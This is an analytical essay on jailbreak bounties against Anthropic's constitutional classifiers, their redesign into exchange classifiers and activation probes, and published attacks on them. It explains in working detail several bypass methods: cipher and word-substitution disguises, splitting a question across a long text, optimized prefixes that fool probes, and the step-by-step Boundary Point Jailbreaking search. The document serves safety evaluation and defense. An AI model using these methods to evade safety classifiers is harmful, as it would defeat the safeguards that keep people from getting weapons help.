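In August 2024, Anthropic began recruiting for the first bounty, which offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). From 800 applications, it invited 405 people based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active because each sent at least 15 queries and was blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

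Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a description of the system's architecture. The prototype used fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. The team had set the classifiers for maximum robustness, and they would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

Each question had its own grading rubric. To write it, the team collected answers from a model without safeguards and listed the key facts that these answers tended to contain. A language model then counted how many of those facts appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average score. For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

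None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required answers about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report contained answers to more than five questions. The best participant got answers to six across all their reports. The hardest question had only 4 successful reports, while the easiest had more than 30. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, so Anthropic still paid out $95,000 in total.

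Most of the high-scoring reports exploited the grading. Participants replaced a dangerous question with a vaguer, more innocent one, or asked for very long answers that were likely to mention some of the facts in the rubric. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers much less useful than an unguarded model's. They designed the defense, but their judgment fits their observation that the successful reports included no well-known universal jailbreaks, which keep the harmful intent explicit.

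A bug in the software around the classifiers made one report look like a universal jailbreak at first. The software sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

The bounty also produced some evidence on how the layers combined. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the participants' prompts and ran them through versions of the system with fewer safeguards:

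| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first rate is low because participants had often changed a question so much that even an unguarded model's answer didn't address the original. Refusal training stopped few of the remaining attacks. The input classifier stopped most of them, and the output classifier then stopped about three-quarters of those that got through. To tell whether the two classifiers failed independently, one would have to compare that fraction with the output classifier's performance on all the prompts, including those the input classifier caught. The prompts were mostly failed attempts, so the 0.5% describes an average prompt, and one can infer little from it about the best attack someone might find.

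### A week in public

The public demo ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and was open to anyone. It had eight levels, each with one question, all about chemical weapons. An automated grader checked each submitted answer against one from a model without safeguards. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

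Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. In a 9 February post quoted by The Decoder (2025), Anthropic researcher Jan Leike reported one complete pass and no universal jailbreak yet. By the end, Anthropic had recognized one universal jailbreak, by a two-person team. It considered a second borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and make substantial changes for some others. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, the bug bounty company that ran both events with Anthropic. The four winners shared $55,000.

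Anthropic's update on the demo lists the methods that worked best. Some participants used ciphers and other encodings to get past the output classifier, or replaced dangerous words with harmless ones. Others used prompt injection or set up role-play, often in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

Ciphers and substitutions exploited the split between the input and output classifiers. Once a message that set up a code got past the input classifier, the same code could also get a response past the output classifier, which did not have the key. Anthropic later replaced the two with an exchange classifier.

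The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most users ran it again. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome without these errors. The company regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

### Why the outcomes differ

The two events had little in common beyond the basic design of the defense.

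| | Prototype bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | Ten | Eight |
| People | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one level, from 13,960 users |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Feedback | One resubmission for most of the program | Automated grading during the attack |
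| Answered every question | No single report | Four participants |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

The refusal rate is probably the most important difference. A system that blocks 44% of ordinary traffic leaves an attacker very few ways to phrase a request. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the demo system, but it had announced an updated design that raised the rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and it presented the demo as a test under real-world conditions. If the demo's thresholds were close to those of the updated design, its attackers faced a much more permissive defense.

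Sharma and colleagues had evidence that lowering the refusal rate needn't reduce robustness. They trained improved classifiers that covered the first bounty's subjects and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. When they replayed the bounty participants' prompts, even fewer succeeded than against the prototype. But as the team acknowledges, the participants had written those prompts to beat a different system. The demo tested this newer generation of classifiers live, though on a different subject, and they were less robust than the replay might have suggested.

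Complete success was also easier with eight questions instead of ten, though the difficulty of the hardest question probably matters more than the number of questions. If one question resists nearly every method, as the hardest one did in the first bounty, then whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak depends on that question alone. Anthropic chose different questions for the demo, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the new questions.

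The demo's grader gave attackers something close to the stepwise feedback that makes a search efficient. They could revise an answer until it passed and then move on to the next level. The demo also attracted many more people, with a much wider range of skills.

Chance could explain much of the difference in universal jailbreaks even if both systems were equally difficult to break. The demo's rate was one discovery per 3,700 hours. At that rate, the expected number of discoveries in the first bounty's 4,720 hours is about 1.3. If discoveries arrive at random, the probability of seeing none is then $e^{-1.3}$, or about 27%. The difference in complete passes is harder to attribute to chance, because four participants answered every question in the demo.

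In 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* summed up this history as a bug bounty program in which participants found one universal jailbreak. That result came from the demo, while the thousands of hours of testing that produced no universal jailbreak were on a prototype that refused too many requests to be deployed.

### The case for counting partial jailbreaks

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected on the day Anthropic published the first bounty's results that it had required a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

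Sharma and colleagues justify the high bar by non-experts' need for reliable help at nearly every step, and illustrate the argument with a simple model in which a process has $N$ steps and all of them must succeed. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their best participant got full detail on six of ten questions. If an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise, the average chance of success per step is

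$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

An attacker with an unguarded model would complete all 50 steps with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. With the guarded model, the probability is $0.77^{50}$, or about 2 in a million. Sharma and colleagues simulated the process and reported a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

That number depends heavily on the assumptions. For a process of 10 steps, the same arithmetic gives an eightfold reduction. If the attacker in the 50-step process can retry each failed step once, with a fresh chance of success, the chance per step rises to $1 - 0.23^2$, or about 95%, with the guarded model and to 99.75% with the unguarded one. The attacker then completes all 50 steps 7% of the time with the guarded model and 88% of the time without safeguards, a 13-fold reduction. A retry that relies on the same incomplete answer would help less. Sharma and colleagues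 call their mathematical model illustrative and acknowledge that people could recover from some errors by asking more questions.

The demo's results strengthen Willison's objection. Three of the four winners obtained detailed answers to all eight questions without a jailbreak that Anthropic considered fully universal. For someone who wants those eight answers, the only disadvantage of using several methods is the extra time. A universal jailbreak matters more when attackers don't know in advance what they will need to ask, or want to share the method with people who couldn't develop their own.

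The objection applies more to the headline result than to the research paper, because Sharma and colleagues published the partial results and the bounty paid for them. Anthropic's later work made partial success part of the main measure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight questions, it gets at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

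### What a bounty can establish

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a bounty without one gives only statistical evidence. Suppose participants find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that they find none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate that would still produce an empty result 5% of the time is

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

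For the first bounty, Anthropic's mean estimate of 4,720 hours gives an upper limit on the discovery rate of about one per 1,600 hours. The lower end of its interval, the source of the "over 3,000 hours" in the headlines, gives about one per 1,100. One person working full time could put in either number of hours in less than a year. So even if the result is taken at face value, finding nothing in thousands of hours doesn't rule out a small, determined group finding a universal jailbreak.

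Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against the time 69 participants reported, and warn that participants may have overstated it. For the demo, Anthropic's total of 3,700 hours covers only people who passed at least one level, which excludes most casual visitors but also anyone skilled who failed the first one. All users together spent more than 10,000 hours.

Adding up hours also treats short efforts by many people as equal to a long effort by one. The 339 people in the demo averaged about 11 hours each, and the active participants in the first bounty about 26. An attack that takes one person 100 hours to develop could easily go undiscovered in both, despite totals in the thousands of hours. This matters because attackers learn as they go. All four complete passes in the demo came in its last two days, though the prizes announced on the third day may also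 have drawn more effort.

Anthropic followed the demo with a bounty on an updated system protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and raised the maximum reward to $25,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports tests of a system with separate input and output classifiers guarding the same model. Across 695,000 queries, participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Four of these produced answers to every question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The participants who found those four reported spending 27 hours on average, which is long enough to deter a casual user but not someone seriously trying to build a weapon.

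Bounty participants had some advantages that real attackers lack. Anthropic notes that participants learned from a grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal might have to follow the instructions to find out. An attacker trained in chemistry would depend less on such a grader, but Anthropic is mainly worried about people without that training. Anthropic also left the demo's classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers after a successful jailbreak.

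Other differences made the participants weaker than some real attackers. Anthropic had selected the first group partly for their ethics, and the rewards were small next to what a state or a well-funded criminal group could spend. Participants also had little reason to improve an attack once it produced answers half as detailed as the unguarded model's, because that was enough to earn the reward. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks.

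The limit on discovery rates therefore applies only to attackers with skills, tools and patience similar to the participants'. When Anthropic later tested a newer system, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that made it answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and what *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes as substantial effort.

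Outsiders also see only what the developer chooses to publish. Anthropic's continuing bounty offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, but its rules, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), forbid participants to disclose their findings without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem. This secrecy keeps effective attacks away from people who would misuse them, but outsiders can't conclude from a year without public reports that participants found nothing.

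## Attacks through the gaps between input and output classifiers

In the system that the public attacked in February 2025, one classifier read the user's message and another read only the model's answer. Anthropic's January 2026 paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that got past these classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks a forbidden question into pieces, scatters them through a long harmless text such as a codebase, and has the model reassemble and answer the question. In an output-obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals. An attacker can use both at once.

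Suppose a developer forbids a chatbot from explaining how to bake bread. A user pastes in a camping packing list with the words of a question about baking scattered among the entries, and asks the chatbot to piece the question together and answer it, writing "sand" for flour and "tent" for oven. The input classifier receives a packing list with some odd instructions. The output classifier receives advice to wet the sand, leave it overnight and put it in a hot tent. Nobody could learn to bake from that answer alone, so the output classifier correctly passes it, but the user knows the code and can bake the bread.

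Training the output classifier better can't close this gap. In the extreme case, the message contains a secret key and the model encrypts its answer with that key. An output classifier without the key can't distinguish an encrypted answer about bread from one about camping, so it can stop the first only by blocking both.

The input classifier is better placed to catch these attacks, because the message contains all the pieces of the question and the code used to disguise the answer. Anthropic had trained it to block messages that arrange for unreadable answers. The well-hidden questions it passed looked harmless on the surface, but a more capable classifier might have caught them. Many of the disguised answers were also readable without the question, so some of these failures were ordinary misses by the output classifier.

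In the bread example, the attacker divides the evidence so that neither classifier has enough of it. This would work equally well on two classifiers with nothing in common, so correlation between their errors doesn't explain the example.

Anthropic knew about the problem before 2026. Participants in the public demo had used ciphers and word substitutions, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more advanced versions of these attacks by government testers in the United States and Britain. The testers split harmful text into harmless-looking fragments and built a universal jailbreak that encoded entire exchanges. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to the universal jailbreak. The testers could practice on unguarded models and see the classifiers' scores, so their success doesn't show how long an outsider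 would have needed.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

A model working in code has to decode the question, solve it and disguise the answer, which leaves more room for mistakes. Anthropic's researchers measured the drop in accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The model therefore lost about 85% of its above-chance accuracy under the first attack and about half under the second. Both attacks split up the question and disguised the answer, but neither disguised it in a way that can only be decoded with the question, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose with a code like the one in the bread example.

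The large difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce a model's accuracy less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on five sets of biology and general science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%, and even when jailbroken it did better on every set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Stronger models lose less partly because they can read ciphers that weaker ones can't.

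The low average loss of ability for Opus 4.6 makes attackers look better off than they were, since most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Complex ciphers that got through 52% to 92% of the time reduced the model's ability by about a third. Losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task. But Zhu and colleagues also tested an automated attack that evaded the classifiers without disguising the question, and it reduced the models' ability by less than 5%. They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe.

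### The redesign

Anthropic's first change was to use one classifier, called an exchange classifier, to read both sides of the conversation. It first scores the user's message alone, then reads the answer in small batches as the model writes it, together with the question and everything written so far. In the bread example, it would read about wet sand after reading that sand means flour. Reconstruction attacks also become easier to detect, because the model often reassembles the question in its answer, in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block.

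The researchers ran their standard input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, on whole exchanges without training it specially for the task. It was larger than the output classifier it replaced, so the safeguards needed 50% more computation.

A two-stage cascade reduced the compute the safeguards needed. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a second classifier three times its size. The first stage uses about 33% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the second uses about 10%, so the small classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's total. Together with newer models and software improvements, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier alone cut it by a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade.

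The final version replaces the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe. At each token $t$, the probe multiplies the activations from every layer of the protected model by learned weights and adds them up to get a score $z_t$. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

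Training a probe for streamed answers is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer often opens with harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect them. The researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and weighted the training loss at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

A position with a low score gets almost no weight, so the probe isn't penalized for rating a harmless opening as harmless, even if harmful content follows. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a high weight, which is appropriate because a single alarm can stop the answer once the probe is deployed.

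When the probe's score exceeds a low threshold, an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two. Let $z_p$ be the probe's score, $z_c$ the external classifier's score, $a$ the threshold for escalating and $b$ the threshold for blocking. The answer continues as long as

$$z_p \le a \quad \text{or} \quad 0.55\,z_p + 0.45\,z_c \le b.$$

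In December 2025, the researchers tested this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. The 0.38% figure wasn't statistically significant, and the newer paper's own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate systems, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%, although the traffic may have differed. Its main improvement is that it takes less compute to run. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so scientists may be refused more often than the overall rate suggests.

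### The red-teaming counts

Anthropic paid testers to attack each version and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out detailed enough answers to more than five of the eight questions. The first five columns of the table come from the paper. The paper doesn't include intervals for the discovery rates, so the last column adds exact 95% Poisson intervals based on the counts.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) |
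|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) |
| Probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |

For a count of $k$, the lower limit is the expected number $\mu_L$ at which $k$ or more discoveries would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the expected number $\mu_U$ at which $k$ or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. For the exchange classifier's two vulnerabilities, the limits are 0.24 and 7.22. Dividing them by 0.226 million queries gives the interval in the table.

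The paper reports 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt with the exchange classifier than with separate classifiers. The two intervals overlap almost completely, though overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. A direct comparison is more informative. Testers found 15 vulnerabilities in the two systems combined, and 24.5% of the queries went to the exchange classifier. If both systems were equally hard to break, the chance that the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 is

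$$\sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{15}{j}\, 0.245^{\,j}\, 0.755^{\,15-j} \approx 0.25.$$

A result at least this favorable would therefore happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.5-fold to 19-fold, and a value of 0.5 would mean the exchange classifier is twice as vulnerable as the old pair. The counts are compatible with the 2.2-fold gain but can't establish it.

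Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the old one, a result that good would happen about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that the redesign helped, provided the testing was equally demanding throughout. The calculation also assumes the vulnerabilities were found independently, although one tester's success could lead to several related attacks.

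Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with their grading rubrics, which probably made attacks easier. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so testers may have reported fewer partial attacks, including some that would have counted as high-risk. Queries no longer used up testers' credits, so testers may have sent more of them per idea, which would lower the rate of high-risk attacks found per query even if the system were no harder to break.

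### The claim of no universal jailbreak

Anthropic announced that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system had produced no universal jailbreak. In the paper, this means no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. By the same arithmetic as for the first bounty, finding nothing in 1,736 hours is compatible with a true rate of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work. This limit is weaker than the first bounty's because the testing was shorter.

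A footnote in the paper gives a reason to take that limit seriously. The bounty on the two-stage system had also produced no fully detailed universal jailbreak, but outside experts with automated tools later found some. Those attacks might not work on the final system, which has a different first stage, but they show that a bounty can miss jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers find. The paper reports no comparable expert attack on the final system, so it can't show whether the probe closed the gap between bounty participants and those experts.

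A month later, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reported an automated universal jailbreak of the classifiers that guarded Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. The trial of the final system began four days later, so the jailbreak probably targeted an earlier version.

### Whether one classifier is a single point of failure

A classifier that reads the whole exchange has all the information the separate classifiers had. In principle, it could classify the question alone, the answer alone and the two together, and block the exchange if any of them looked harmful. Merging the classifiers therefore removes the gap that the bread example relies on, which no improvement to the old output classifier could have done.

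The disadvantage is that an attacker now has one model to fool instead of two. An exchange classifier always reads the attacker's own words, whereas the old output classifier read them only if the attacker got the chatbot to repeat them, as STACK does. The government testers had demonstrated this risk in early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which failed completely when a message falsely stated that a person had reviewed it. Anthropic fixed that weakness. McKenzie and colleagues' concern about one phrase fooling two classifiers is greater here, because the same model judges both the message and the exchange.

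Keeping an output classifier alongside the exchange classifier would give some protection against such phrases. The paper mentions this option, but its researchers chose the simpler design and report no test of the combination. Their results weakly suggest that merging the input and output classifiers was better than keeping them separate. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such attacks on the separate classifiers.

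Later attacks show that fooling a single classifier is a practical risk. Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack that puts a short optimized text before an otherwise readable question. It evaded Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. The classifier assesses the question and answer together, but this did not help when the added text disrupted its judgment of both. Davies and colleagues recommend that developers avoid single points of failure and combine real-time checks with later analysis of requests.

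The final system brings back a second detector, and the earlier comparison of scores showed that the probe and the external classifiers make different errors. But as in any cascade, the second stage checks only what the first escalates, so an attack that evades the first stage doesn't have to evade the second.

The low escalation threshold partly makes up for this. The probe escalates about 1 in 18 real exchanges, roughly 110 times as many as the system refuses. To avoid the second stage, an attack must score as less harmful on the probe than those escalated exchanges, which is much harder than staying below the threshold for a refusal. Whether that is hard enough depends on how well an attacker can control the model's activations.

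### Attacks on probes

Research on small open models only partly supports Anthropic's argument that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, first confirmed that probes on Llama 3 8B catch ordinary jailbreaks well. The better probes usually caught more than 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless inputs.

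The team then optimized attacks to minimize the sum of two losses, one for failing to get the harmful answer and one for the probe's score. The probes' detection rate often fell from 100% to 0%, and the model still gave harmful answers about 90% of the time. The strongest attacks added 16 arbitrary embedding vectors to the model's input, which requires white-box access. Attacks made of real text fooled the probes less completely. The team had to optimize these separately for each request, using the model's output probabilities and the probe's score, and found no universal version. Users of a commercial chatbot normally can't see the probe's score, so they would find these text attacks harder to carry out.

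Bailey and colleagues also found weaknesses that different layers shared. When they attacked a model trained with circuit breakers, the resulting activations evaded many probes, even though the attack wasn't designed to fool them. The circuit breakers and the probes apparently relied on similar signs of harm, so an attack that removed those signs defeated both. An attack built against one kind of probe also often worked on another. These results are a reason to be cautious about counting a probe and a model's own safety training as separate protections, though Anthropic's probe and model may overlap less.

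Retraining the probe for 70 rounds didn't stop the attacks. In each round, the team trained a new probe on all the attacks so far and then attacked it again. Each new probe caught every earlier attack, but even in the last rounds the attacker could find one that it missed. The attacks showed their clearest limit on a harder task, writing database queries. When the team hid the activations associated with this task, the model still wrote queries but made more mistakes, a loss in performance similar to that from disguising an answer.

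Researchers have since broken newer detectors in much the same way. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes an adaptive attack on HiddenDetect, which compares a model's activations with those typical of refusals. The attack got harmful output without being detected 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports up to 53.4% attack success against JBShield, another activation-based defense, in settings where its designers had reported 0%.

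The second paper also proposes a replacement defense that the strongest attacker beat only 7% of the time, with 13 times the computation. The defense checks whether the activations related to refusal have their normal pattern across the model. An attacker has to suppress those activations to get an answer, but suppressing them disturbs the pattern. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also finds that some activations related to harm can persist when a jailbreak succeeds. A detector that reads activations the model needs would be a much better layer than the probes that Bailey and colleagues broke. So far, though, the 7% figure comes only from the defense's designers.

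In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini, but they acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their main probe missed 2.4% of requests altered with existing jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 8.7%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the requests as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. A developer who tested only existing jailbreaks would have wrongly expected the probe to catch more of the rewritten requests than Flash. The rewrites weren't a strong attack, because Gemini wrote each one in a single try without learning how the detectors had responded.

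Kramár and colleagues at Google also found that a linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, mostly code, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Their main probe, which takes the highest average over any short stretch of text, missed only 3%. Anthropic's probe also averages over short stretches, which should help. But Anthropic's researchers compared detectors on stored exchanges cut to 20,000 tokens, while Google's long inputs averaged more than 900,000, so the comparison can't show how the probe handles a question scattered through a text that long.

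## Automated attacks that see only whether a message was blocked

McKenzie and colleagues' automated search made no progress against Claude Opus 4's input classifier until a person had found a partial way past it. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), a method that doesn't need a person to find a partial bypass first. BPJ got harmful questions past the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and past GPT-5's input classifier, and its only feedback was whether the system had blocked each attempt.

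### The problem with yes-or-no feedback

BPJ looks for a prefix, a piece of text that makes a classifier accept whatever harmful question follows it. The simplest search starts with random text, changes one token at a time and keeps the changes that help, but with black-box access it is hard to tell which ones do. Suppose a classifier blocks any message it scores above 0.5, and a change to the prefix lowers a question's score from 0.99 to 0.95. An attacker who could see the scores would keep that change, but one with black-box access sees only that the message was blocked both times.

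Davies and colleagues analyze the search as a form of evolution, in which a population of prefixes mutates and only the best survive. Let $p$ be the share of the population that already gets the question through, and let $\alpha$ be the share that survives each round. As long as $p$ is smaller than $\alpha$, selection raises the successful share by

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,p.$$

If the attack keeps the best half of its prefixes, the share that gets through, $p$, doubles in a round. But if $p$ is zero, selection has no effect and the search moves at random.

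McKenzie and colleagues' algorithm could detect partial progress against weaker classifiers because it tried each candidate attack on 16 different requests, and a candidate could get some of them through before it worked on all of them. Davies and colleagues argue that this method fails against the best deployed classifiers, which block nearly every question on the forbidden subject, whatever random text precedes it.

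### Easier targets made with noise

BPJ makes its own easy questions by replacing random characters in a hard one. Imagine again a developer who forbids advice on baking bread. The question "how do I bake bread" has 19 characters, counting spaces. Replacing three of them might give "how #o I b#ke br#ad", which a good classifier would probably still recognize. Replacing 15 would leave almost nothing recognizable. Davies and colleagues found that the chance of a block fell gradually as they replaced more characters, both on Anthropic's classifiers and on the other systems they tried.

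This gradual change gives the search something to measure. Let $x$ be the harmful question and $a$ a prefix. Let $q$ be the share of characters replaced, and $N_{q,x}$ the set of possible damaged versions with their probabilities. Write $\mathcal{C}(ax') = 1$ if the classifier passes the damaged question $x'$ with the prefix in front, and 0 if it blocks it. BPJ tries to increase

$$f_q(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_{q,x}}\left[\mathcal{C}(ax')\right],$$

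which is the share of damaged versions that the prefix gets through. With no noise, $f_0(a)$ can only be 0 or 1. With some noise it can take values in between, so two prefixes that both fail on the intact question may still differ. One might get 30% of the damaged versions through and the other 34%.

The attacker sends garbled questions only to improve its prefixes and has no use for the answers. BPJ starts at a high noise level. When the best prefix passes often enough on a fresh sample, BPJ lowers the noise and keeps improving the same prefixes. It stops when a prefix reliably gets the ungarbled question through.

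The method assumes that prefixes that do well on damaged questions tend to be closer to working on the intact one. This could be false, because a prefix might succeed at high noise only by making the classifier more sensitive to the garbling. Davies and colleagues expect such prefixes to drop in rank as the noise decreases, while prefixes that work for other reasons keep their rank. They identify this condition mathematically but don't prove that real classifiers satisfy it. In their test runs, the noise mostly fell quickly, with some long plateaus that the search eventually got past.

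### Choosing test questions that separate the attacks

The search is still slow with noise alone, because changing a single token usually has very little effect on the pass rate. An attacker using conventional statistics would need about 2,000 randomly damaged questions for each prefix to distinguish a 30% pass rate from a 34% one, and the search may have to test thousands of changes.

BPJ saves queries by choosing the damaged questions carefully. Suppose it has three prefixes and tries each on six damaged questions:

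| Damaged question | Prefix A | Prefix B | Prefix C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
| 4 | Blocked | Blocked | Passed |
| 5 | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| 6 | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Total passed | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Questions 1 and 2 add nothing to any prefix's total, and questions 5 and 6 add two to every total. Without those four questions, A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2 out of 2, so their ranking stays the same. The attacker could have learned it from 6 queries instead of 18.

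Questions 3 and 4 are boundary points, which are damaged questions that are blocked with some of the current prefixes but not with others. BPJ keeps only these. Changing one token in a prefix could unblock a question that is blocked with every current prefix, but such a small change rarely makes that much difference.

Boundary points can be rare among randomly damaged questions. If a fraction $Z$ of damaged questions are boundary points, a random set of $k$ questions contains none with probability $(1-Z)^k$. With $Z = 0.05$ and $k = 10$, this probability is about 60%. In those rounds every current prefix would get the same score, so selection would be random.

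Finding boundary points also takes queries, because BPJ must try each damaged question with every current prefix. With ten prefixes and $Z = 0.05$, it would spend about 200 queries on each boundary point, or 2,000 on a set of ten. It could then test each new prefix with 10 queries, whereas a random set would need about 200 questions to include as many boundary points. After 11 new prefixes, the search would have saved more queries than it spent finding the boundary points, provided they stayed informative that long. Testing every prefix on the same questions also makes the comparison fairer, because an unusually easy question helps all of them equally.

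In each round, BPJ picks a prefix from its population and adds, deletes or replaces one random token. The new version replaces the worst prefix in the population if it passes more boundary points. BPJ finds a new boundary point when every prefix passes an existing one or every prefix fails it. Davies and colleagues withheld their code, the prefixes that worked on deployed systems, and the additional techniques they used to make the search faster and more stable.

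The closest precedent is the Boundary Attack on image classifiers, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2018. Like BPJ, it needs only the classifier's final decision. It starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it in small steps toward the original image, keeping each step that leaves the classifier wrong. The attacker can easily measure progress by calculating the distance between the two images. A jailbreak prefix has no such distance, so BPJ spends most of its queries working out whether a change was an improvement.

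A question that gets through with every prefix gives the search no information for comparing prefixes. The search therefore needs some of its attempts to be blocked, and account monitoring may detect the pattern.

### Baselines and transfer on a small classifier

Davies and colleagues first tried BPJ on a classifier they made by prompting GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to answer only whether it would block or allow a message. They ran separate searches on five HarmBench questions. Runs on one of the questions took about 25,000 to 30,000 queries.

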